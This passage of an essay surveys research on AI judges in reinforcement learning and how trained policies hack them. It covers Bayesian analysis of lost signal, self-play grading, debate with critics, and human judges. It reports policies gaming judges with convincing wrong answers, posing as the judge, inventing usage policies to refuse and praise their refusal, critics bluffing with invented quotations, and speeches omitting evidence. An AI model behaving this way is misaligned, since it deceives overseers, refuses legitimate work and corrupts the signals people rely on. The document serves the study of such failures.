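Penalties worked better. An AI auditor compared each speech with the evidence, and the policy lost 0.3 for each kind of forbidden tactic it had used. These were the results after 200 steps of training:

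| Preparation before training with penalties | Change in forbidden tactics (smaller / larger policy) | Change in persuasive effect (smaller / larger policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | −57% / −55% | +27% / +26% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −72% / −61% | +31% / +49% |

The policies thus became more persuasive and used fewer forbidden tactics, though their persuasive effect rose less than under the unpenalised reward, which increased it by about 76% and 132%. Good demonstrations helped most in combination with penalties, perhaps because they included honest ways to persuade that the policy would not have found by itself. The pattern was similar with a 14-billion-parameter policy and with a different AI juror. Penalties also reduced forbidden tactics in two other settings, persuading a house buyer and giving nutrition advice.

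Penalties reduced pressure on the juror more than they reduced distortion of the facts. One reason may be that the auditor counted the kinds of tactic in a speech, not how often each was used. A speech with six invented facts was penalised no more than a speech with one, so the penalty did not discourage further fabrication after the first.

The same AI model also measured the improvement. Penalising what a monitor sees can hide misbehaviour instead of removing it, and the count of forbidden tactics would fall either way. To check the auditor, doctoral students in computer science reviewed its verdicts on 30 games, some played by penalised policies, and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. This is reassuring about the tactics on the list, although 30 games is a small sample and the students reviewed the auditor's verdicts instead of judging the games from scratch.

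Checks of this kind don't cover tactics missing from the list. In the case of the stolen clothes, a policy trained with guidance, demonstrations and penalties invented no confession or video. Its first speech raised the juror's estimate of guilt to 35%. Its second repeated the same evidence in stronger language, and the estimate rose to 82%. Neither speech mentioned that one defendant's wife had testified to carrying the bag into her own room. The rules allowed a prosecutor to leave that out, and the juror, who could not see the evidence, had no way of knowing it had been omitted.

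## How the ratings lose information

In the trial over the stolen clothes, a speech that only repeated old evidence made the juror much surer of guilt, but that change carried no information about the defendants. The fourth premise is that training has a similar effect on judges' verdicts in general, so that approval rises while each verdict carries less information about the quality of the answer.

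### What an approval is worth

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers she accepts 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an accepted answer is right:

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{0.6\times 0.9}{0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.2}=\frac{0.54}{0.62}\approx 87\%$$

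If training raises the judge's false-positive rate to 80% and changes nothing else, then of every 100 answers she judges, she accepts 32 wrong ones instead of 8. The chance that an accepted answer is right falls to 63%, only slightly above the 60% she would get by accepting everything.

| | False-positive rate 20% | False-positive rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 62% | 86% |
| Right among accepted answers | 87% | 63% |
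| Right among rejected answers | 16% | 43% |
| Reward gap between right and wrong answers | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Information in each verdict | 0.39 bits | 0.014 bits |

The reward gap is based on a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, so right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2 or 0.8. The last row shows how much a verdict reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. A verdict that removed all doubt about an answer with an even chance of being right would provide one bit.

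The judge's false-positive rate depends on which wrong answers she sees. If training replaces clumsy mistakes with convincing ones, the rate rises even though she judges exactly as before.

The share of right answers among accepted ones can also mislead, because it can be high even when the judge is poor. If the policy got 90% of its answers right, 91% of accepted answers would be right even at a false-positive rate of 80%, and nearly all of that 91% would come from the policy's accuracy. The reward gap is a better measure of the training signal because it doesn't depend on how many answers are right.

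### What a smaller gap does to learning

Optimisation increases a feature at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. For correctness, when a share $a$ of answers is right, that covariance is

$$a(1-a)\times(\text{true-positive rate}-\text{false-positive rate})$$

In the example it falls from 0.168 to 0.024, so the share of right answers grows one seventh as fast. Telling right answers from wrong ones by their average reward now takes 49 times as many verdicts for the same confidence. Other features may affect acceptance as much as before. If a confident tone raises the chance of acceptance by ten percentage points, its effect was one seventh that of being right and is now equal to it.

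Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to the same question and scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts every answer in a group, the policy learns nothing from that group. With eight answers that each have an independent 62% chance of acceptance, this happens in about 2% of groups. At 86%, it happens in 30%. When the judge accepts seven answers and rejects one, GRPO pushes the policy away from the rejected answer seven times as hard as it pushes towards each accepted one, and in the example 43% of rejected answers are right.

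A developer can count uniform groups without gold labels, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses this count to compare AI judges. But a low count shows only that a judge distinguishes between answers, which it might be doing by tone.

### Small policies and frozen judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the loss directly, with language models as judges. He trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers. He paired them with eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, making twelve policy-judge pairs in all. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and was asked whether the solution's final answer was right. The reward was the judge's adjusted probability of "yes". Training never changed the judges, and the policies were not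 penalised for drift.

These are seven of the twelve pairs, with percentages before and after training:

| Judge | Policy | Accuracy on new problems | Judge's acceptance of those answers | False-positive rate on training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33 → 2 | 62 → 100 | 43 → 99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 33 → 21 | 59 → 94 | 27 → 89 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 33 → 30 | 60 → 88 | 28 → 76 |
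| Qwen 1.5B | 0.5B | 33 → 9 | 68 → 100 | 45 → 99 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 | 27 → 86 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.5B | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 | 16 → 47 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 | 22 → 54 |

Acceptance rose in all eleven pairs for which Wang recorded it. Average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four points in any pair, and it fell sharply under the weaker judges. The judges' ratings had carried a usable signal before training. Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of the untrained policy's right answers. At that threshold, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a reward gap of about 0.64 with the smaller policy.

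The mistakes the judges missed were ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest Qwen judge scored this solution 0.82.

To test whether the judges had caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' verdicts had limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges may not have caused its failure to improve. They do seem to have caused its collapse to 2% or 9%, since it kept its accuracy when it trained on true answers. Wang ran this control only twice for each policy.

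Training tended to fool judges less deeply in the end if they were better at telling right from wrong at the start (a rank correlation of −0.69). In all three families, the larger judge was also harder to fool, although the OLMo difference was borderline. Across families, size was a poor guide to how easily a judge was fooled, as the table's three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

Wang also tested whether hacking depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a bigger lead over the smaller policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one. Yet the smaller judge's false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% about 3.5 times sooner. This suggests that the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy.

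Twelve pairs are too few to establish that. They share judges and policies, each has only two to four runs, and the statistical test could not separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved nearly as many of the problems (58.5% against 61%), so the experiment provides little evidence about policies much more capable than their judges. Wang cites work at Google DeepMind that did use a weaker judge and found that weakening it further sped up the hacking. He discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction, and says he checked all the numbers.

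### A model that grades its own answers

In Wang's experiments the judge was a separate model. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied *self-play*, in which one model writes answers and judges them. Developers like this arrangement because it needs no human labels. For each GSM8K question, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers and judged each one without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used direct preference optimisation to make the model favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by requiring a rigid answer format that suppressed its usual reasoning.

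After two rounds, the model approved of 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy went from 21% to 20%. In one run, the reward gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 0.31 to 0.06. By Bayes' rule, an accepted answer in that run was right about 28% of the time before training and 21% after, hardly more often than an answer picked at random. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, approval did not inflate and accuracy rose by three points.

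Zhou's explanation is that a judge who sees an answer but has no reference scores how plausible it looks. If $a$ is the share of right answers, approval overstates accuracy by

$$\text{approval}-a=(1-a)\times\text{false-positive rate}-a\times(1-\text{true-positive rate})$$

Approval can never overstate a model's accuracy, $a$, by more than $1-a$. This is simple arithmetic, because approval can't exceed 100%, although Zhou calls the bound falsifiable. If a model is usually right, approval can't overstate its accuracy by much, whatever the judge's weaknesses. The experiments show how close training came to the limit. With reasoning suppressed, approval overstated accuracy by 73.5 points out of a possible 79. When the model could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was 9 points out of a possible 16.

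Multiplying the untrained policy's error rate by the judge's initial false-positive rate gives a rough warning of hacking before training begins. Wang tried this on eight of his own policy-judge pairs, and the product ranked them by depth of hacking slightly better than the judge's ability alone did.

The policy's mistakes also became more convincing to models that had played no part in the training. A Llama judge went from accepting 48% of its wrong answers to 57%, and a Gemma judge from 76% to 92%, so the policy had found more than quirks of its own judgement. A panel that required three judges to agree still accepted 55%. Wang's results were more mixed. Mistakes learned against his 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, but those learned against larger Qwen judges fooled it to some extent. Perhaps a weak judge has so many faults that a policy can succeed by exploiting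 ones that other judges don't share.

When Zhou repeated self-play with a Gemma policy, hacking appeared in only three of five runs, where approval rose by 16 to 21 points with no detectable change in accuracy. Approval didn't rise in the other two.

### Solving the problem before judging the answer

The Qwen model could solve 93% of these problems when it worked them out for itself. If it solved them independently of the answer it was judging, it would accept a wrong answer only when it made the same mistake, which could be at most 7% of the time. But when Zhou told it to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful, it accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers, so seeing an answer must have influenced its calculation.

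Zhou then made the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished worked about as well, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers. When self-play used this hidden-answer check as its reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audits. The verdicts still separated right answers from wrong ones, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve in two short rounds.

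The fix needs a judge that can solve the problem. On a set of programming tasks, committing to a solution first helped the larger judges but slightly harmed one with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The fix also needs answers that the judge can compare exactly. Two good replies to a request for advice may have no sentence in common, so a judge who writes her own reply first can't check whether another reply matches it.

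### When people disagree with the judge

For open-ended text, comparing an AI judge's scores with human judgements can show whether the scores still reflect quality. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the next line of everyday conversations. An AI judge compared the model's line with what the person had really said, and scored it for similar meaning and for including all the same information. Two people then chose between the model's line and the real one in 100 samples, without knowing which was which.

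| Training | How often people preferred the model's line |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Reward from the AI judge | Never |
| Imitation of the real lines | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for making the real line more probable | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, but people disliked the resulting lines because they were long and ingratiating, full of affirmations and side details. A line that covers everything the real speaker might have said will include the right information, but it doesn't sound like conversation.

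This AI judge failed even though it had the reference, which the judges in the mathematics experiments did not. It may have applied its instructions correctly. Gandhi and colleagues asked it about meaning and completeness, but asked people which line was more natural and appropriate. Part of the failure therefore comes from the researchers' instructions rather than the judge's mistakes. They had tried to include style and intention, but dropped them because the AI judge's scores agreed poorly with people's.

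Another check, which used no judge, measured the probability the model assigned to the real human lines. Imitation training raised this probability. Training with the AI judge lowered it, and the drop was largest when the model reasoned before writing.

### Losing an independent check

The drop in people's preference was informative because their verdicts had not been used in training. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, gave a general argument for keeping a check that is not used in training.

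Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using an advanced AI to design a city's transit system. People inspect the design, and it looks excellent. If the AI has a model of transport but not of what people approve of, its design probably looks good because it is good. If it has used a model of what people approve of, the design may please the inspectors even where it doesn't suit passengers, and the inspectors can't tell because they are using the same judgement that the AI has modelled. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test, where a student who has studied past papers gets a mark that partly reflects his knowledge of those papers rather than of the subject. The Alignment Newsletter made the point in machine learning terms: human approval can serve as a *test set*, a set of examples held back from training, only if the system hasn't already optimised for it.

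Training on verdicts destroys this independence even if the policy has no model of its judge, because the verdicts have already selected its habits. Keeping the judge out of training only partly removes the problem. Suppose 80% of the versions of a system have a serious flaw, and an audit catches 90% of the flawed ones (the figures are invented). Then 8% of versions are flawed and pass. But if the developers discard each version that fails and try again until one passes, 29% of the systems they release will have the flaw. Kumar and Garrabrant recognise this pressure and consider it weaker than training directly on the audit, which seems right. If direct training cut the audit's detection rate to 30%, about 74% of the versions that passed would have the flaw.

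Several people who commented on the essay doubted its advice to develop AI without models of people. One argued that a useful system needs a lot of information about what people want, and that this information amounts to a model of them. A system that passes an audit of whether people like its behaviour must have some of this information. In this view, a less independent audit is a real drawback, but a small one compared with the benefit of a system that better understands its task. Another doubted that anyone could keep such information out, since people design the tasks and supply the data. This objection is stronger now, because language models learn from human writing before any judge rates them.

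Other replies proposed easier ways to achieve independence. One recommended combining safety measures that fail independently, much as a panel of judges helps only if its members make different errors. A second suggested giving the system a deliberately distorted version of human approval, then checking its behaviour against the undistorted version. This would show whether the system can cope with a flawed judge, provided the distortion resembles people's real errors.

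The simplest precaution is to use a different judge for testing than for training. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the same Gemini model supplied the training reward and the test scores, which improved by 3.9 points. When GPT-5.4-mini scored the test instead, the improvement was 2.3 points and could have been due to chance. The second test also used newly generated answers, so the change of judge may not explain the difference.

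A different AI judge can still share the first one's errors. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate the scores of the much larger gpt-oss-120b, then used the small judges to train policies. When the small judges gave a score immediately, the policies' reward rose while the large judge's scores fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. When the small judges reasoned first, both rose. This training therefore succeeded by the usual standard, which is the scores of a stronger judge held back for testing.

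The training had in fact taught the policies to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues found this trick by reading the answers. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a public test of creative writing that uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, a policy with 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

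### Why the developer may see only rising scores

During ordinary training, a developer watches the reward and perhaps a second judge's scores or users' reactions to a trial version. All of these can improve while the false-positive rate rises, because none of them separates right answers from wrong ones.

Even true accuracy can mislead a developer who measures it on the answers generated during training. In eleven of Wang's twelve pairs, the accuracy of these answers rose at first, sometimes by more than 20 points. A policy picks its words partly at random during training, and early training made its choices less random. It therefore gave its most likely answer more often, and that answer was right more often than the random variations. When Wang compared only the most likely answers, he found no detectable improvement in either policy after 50 steps of training with the 3-billion-parameter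 Qwen judge.

Gold labels kept out of training, which Zhou calls a *hidden anchor*, would expose the problem. It doesn't take many labels to detect a large loss of information. If experts check 100 answers and find 40 wrong, a judge with a false-positive rate of 20% will have accepted about 8 of the 40, and a judge with a rate of 80% will have accepted about 32.

A program can check school mathematics, but medical advice or a long report needs an expert. At the $200 per expert check assumed earlier, 100 labels would cost $20,000, and they would be valid only for the answers the experts had read. The policy's mistakes change as training continues, so the developer has to pay for new labels at each stage. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until the audit looks good is also selecting for policies that pass it, so the final labels should come from answers and experts not involved in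 those adjustments.

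## Whether better-equipped judges preserve the signal

Gold labels usually cost too much to replace a judge's verdicts throughout training, but developers can help the judge instead. If approval becomes a worse guide to correctness because judges can't tell right answers from convincing ones, helping them should slow that decline. Each kind of help therefore also tests part of the argument.

### An opposing critic

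In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, a training method in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. A judge who would not have found an error alone may recognise it once an opponent points it out. Debate therefore challenges the first premise, that judges err in regular ways. It also challenges the second, because optimisation is less likely to amplify a trick that an opponent can expose.

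Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI judge. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, while the judge stayed the same throughout. Each round of training worked as follows:

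1. The policy reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The same network, now in the role of critic, reads the solution and writes an objection of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. The solution's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour. The critic's reward is the remaining share.

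Kenton and colleagues compared this with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training on the true answers. They used true answers in the first two cases only to measure how well the verdicts followed the truth. If $a$ is the share of answers that are right and $A$ the share that the judge accepts, the correlation between verdicts and truth is

$$(\text{true-positive rate}-\text{false-positive rate})\times\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{A(1-A)}}$$

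The measure is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It would fall from 0.71 to 0.14 in the earlier example of a judge whose false-positive rate rose from 20% to 80%.

Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily as the reward rose. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
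| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy held |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues care less about these two points than about the stability afterwards, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop.

The policy trained without a critic learned to insert remarks in which it posed as the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time after 30% of the training, and almost always after 60% of the training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy trained with a critic didn't learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

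The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers trained the debating policy at a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch to improve solutions. Slower learning may explain some of the delay in judge hacking, but it is less likely to explain the higher peak. Matches between earlier and later versions of the solver and critic suggested that both stopped improving after about 40% of the training, yet accuracy held beyond that point. The results come from three runs without a critic, four with a critic and one with true answers.

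### Critics that fool the judge

The critic is also trained on the judge's approval, so it can exploit the judge too. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, its objections grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in these runs. The word limits prevented this, but they can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

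Even with a limit, the critic rarely confirmed correct solutions later in training, though it was instructed to and had often done so early on. It stopped conceding as often because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about matters such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, it used capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

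Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment that used easier maths problems and also had a weaker AI judge. The solutions became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with harsh, baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a version with extra turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final message, when the solver could no longer reply.

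Accuracy can still rise under such a judge. Suppose, to use invented figures, that baseless objections lower the acceptance rate of right solutions from 90% to 40% and of wrong ones from 30% to 10%. The gap in average reward between right and wrong solutions shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3, but right solutions still earn more, so training still favours them. A developer who tracked only the false-positive rate, which fell from 30% to 10%, would conclude that the judge had improved.

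Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. When training ends, they keep only the policy's first answer. This is reasonable if the aim is an accurate solution, but the solver and critic share the same weights, so a policy that has practised lying as a critic might lie elsewhere. They leave the effect of debate training on deception in general to future work.

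The team also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further, bringing accuracy close to that of the normal judge with a critic. The solver's reply had made no difference with the normal judge. However, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations from the solution, and the solver replied with accusations and capital letters.

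*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, studied the same question without any training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and an AI judge scored every pair. On programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge scored highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the critiques that lowered a solution's score the most brought no measurable further gain, which suggests that an unoptimised critic is enough.

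That conflicts with the Google DeepMind experiments, in which critics that did not train alongside the solver did no better than having no critic. The difference in method may explain this. During training, a solver meets the same critic on thousands of problems and can learn what that critic overlooks. Best-of-$n$ selection can't learn this because it starts afresh with each question. The main analysis also covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit. In formal mathematical proofs, one of the three kinds of task, letting the solver reply to the critic lowered accuracy.

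The rules of the debate also matter. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou studied misaligned incentives in a different form of debate, whose rewards they had carefully matched to the theory's assumptions.

### Judges who don't check

A critic can also be right and have no effect. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how well AI judges labelled answers to programming problems and visual puzzles, without training any policies. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote and defended an answer. In debate, a copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then gave the verdict.

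The researchers tested each pairing in four arrangements: with or without a critic, and with or without further argument. In 14 of these 20 conditions, at least 70% of the judge's errors were wrong answers it accepted. These errors matter most for training because they reward the model for convincing mistakes.

| Stronger model and judge | Judge's false-positive rate, without → with critic | Correct verdicts in which the judge had checked for itself, without → with critic |
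|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 61% → 33% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 49% → 22% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 70% → 47% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b | 42% → 42% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 38% → 43% | 67% → 53% |

The false-positive rates are calculated from the researchers' counts. The last column is less exact because it comes from an AI model's review of the judges' reasoning, which was partly based on samples.

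The critic helped the first three judges but not the last two. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only when it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats its objections as claims to check. The last two pairings met neither condition. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge replied that the program handled zero as a special case, but the program contained no such instruction.

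Five pairings are too few to separate the two conditions from each other or from general ability. A post about the same research, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes the pattern more simply, as a minimum level of ability the judge must reach.

For labelling, one objection helped as much as several rounds of argument. The critic mattered much less when the larger model replaced the Qwen judge, because the better judge made fewer errors by itself. The benefit of debate fell from 0.14 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. This agrees with Wang's finding that better judges are harder to hack.

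Instructions to be sceptical did not reliably help. One prompt instructed the judge to distrust the model's defence of its own answer and to trace an example independently. With these instructions, the smaller Qwen judge sometimes reported nonexistent bugs in correct programs. Removing them raised its score from 0.69 to 0.77 when it judged without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did worse without the instructions, partly because its verdicts no longer followed the required format.

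### People judging debates

Researchers found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about long texts. Later experiments hid the text from the judge. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes how debaters who had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words could show the judge verified quotations from it. The experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for RLHF because the judge hears only from the side that wants approval.

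In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) that training debaters to win also made judges more accurate, with language models as the judges.

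Wen and colleagues used the same collection of reading questions but no opponent, and their policy became better at misleading people. The contrast suggests that whether persuasiveness helps or harms the judge depends on the presence of an opponent. It does not establish this, because the judges also differed and their policy saw only a fraction of each story. Some of the benefit of debate also came from the quotations, since its advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves.

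In the newest study with people, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid nothing from the judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read one exchange and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

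| What participants received | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, with a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the improvements in the first and last rows were larger than chance would easily explain. Debate helped people whose mistaken beliefs regularly led them to err, which supports the view that better information can reduce such errors. But people still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time after a debate, so their judgements were far from gold labels.

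Debate did not consistently help the AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. When a group of similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of different models, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often.

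Another experiment found the opposite, with AI judges more accurate than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. With debate, these participants were right 70.1% of the time, while AI judges instructed to imitate people with similar backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. So neither people nor AI models are reliably better at judging debates.

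Carro and colleagues showed that an opponent can improve people's judgement of AI arguments, but they did not train the debaters on participants' verdicts. A debater trained on thousands of human verdicts might find weaknesses in people's judgement that these debaters did not.

### Answers that are easier to check

Training can also change the answers instead of the judge. Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained a model to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). This challenges the first premise, as a critic does, because judges should make fewer errors when they can follow an answer. Elasky and colleagues point out that the method optimises for clear reasoning rather than a true conclusion.

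Clear reasoning helps judges only if it exposes mistakes. Wen and colleagues' programming policy produced wrong programs that people approved but could not follow. Getting approval that way would have been harder if the reward had also depended on whether a reader could trace the program. But a neat layout can itself persuade judges, because it looks like the work of someone careful.

Kenton and colleagues tried a much simpler version by asking their policy to write short, numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than without the format and then fell faster. They suspect that the policy put effort into formatting that would otherwise have gone into mathematics. The steps made each claim shorter, but nothing in the reward made a wrong step easier to notice, so the result is evidence against this format, not against training for a verifier.

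They also showed the judge two solutions side by side, hoping that a correct one would help it spot an incorrect one. The policy hacked this judge faster than a judge that saw one solution at a time. It learned the judge's preferences more efficiently from the comparisons, and the judge preferred some solutions for reasons other than correctness.

### Waiting for the consequences

A judge who can't check an answer today may know next week whether it worked. Waiting can undermine the first premise by giving the judge facts she lacked when she read the answer. Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation error shows how much this could help. A judge who sees only a log without CUDA values it at −1.5, although a hidden failure is worth −6. If she always finds out later that the software doesn't work, she values the failure correctly, and hiding errors earns less than a normal installation.

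She may not always find out. Suppose she discovers a share $d$ of the hidden failures and judges the rest by the log. On average she then values a hidden failure at

$$-6d - 1.5(1-d) = -1.5 - 4.5d$$

Hiding a failure is worse for the assistant than showing it only when the expected value of hiding falls below −5, the value of a visible failure. That happens only if the judge discovers more than 78% of the hidden failures. Late verdicts therefore work well against lies that are soon exposed, such as false claims to have made a booking, but do little when an assistant hides a failed booking tool by talking the user out of the trip.

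Delay also has drawbacks. The policy keeps changing while the judge waits, so her verdict may describe answers it no longer gives. Events she has nothing to do with may also decide whether advice turns out well, which adds random error that takes more verdicts to average out.

Developers could avoid the wait by having another model predict the consequences and showing the prediction to the judge. The verdict then depends on how accurate the prediction is. A policy could earn approval for harmful advice if the prediction omits the harm, much as the AI in the vault could earn approval by tampering with the camera.

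### New lessons and reference answers for the judge

Judge hacking builds up because the judge keeps making the same mistakes. Retraining the judge on the policy's latest answers can correct those mistakes, and once the judge has learned to reject a trick, optimisation stops amplifying it.

An experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. They used true answers to train a model to label a fixed solver's work as right or wrong, and it did this reasonably well on new problems. They then rewarded an adviser model for convincing the unchanged judge of the correct verdict, but the adviser improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. Training the judge directly thus seems easier than training an adviser to persuade it of the truth.

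But this training needs true labels for new answers, and at $200 per expert check, 10,000 labels would cost $2 million. Experts also don't get better at finding errors when the policy improves. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than an updated reward model because a critic draws on the policy's abilities.

Giving the judge a reference answer addresses the first premise more directly, because she can compare the model's answer with the reference without solving the problem herself. The run with true answers shows what this could achieve in mathematics. Outside mathematics, a reference is less decisive. The AI judge that compared lines of dialogue with what people had actually said still rewarded lines that people disliked.

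References are also hard to get right. Elasky and colleagues had language models review BigCodeBench, a public set of 1,140 programming tasks with tests, and found quality problems in 646. Some tests rejected programs that followed the task's instructions exactly. In an earlier experiment on the original tasks, adding a critic had appeared to raise the judge's false-positive rate from 30% to 90%. The researchers traced the rise to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests. A judge who used such tests as a reference would have taught the policy to produce programs that satisfied the faulty tests, even where the tests were wrong about the task.

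Rewarding true answers does not guarantee that learning carries over to new problems either. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the gap between the reward on training problems and the reward on new ones was much larger when the reward came from true answers than when it came from the judge. The gap grew when they used only a fifth of the data. They attribute this to the judge having similar weaknesses on every problem, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. Yue and Vance likewise found that a rewarded form of answer carried over to new questions while individual facts did not. A trick learned on a few poorly judged problems could therefore spread to many others.

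### Whether every aid becomes a new target

One objection to all these remedies is that whatever helps the judge also helps determine the reward, so training will teach the policy to exploit that help too. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesise a version of this, that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

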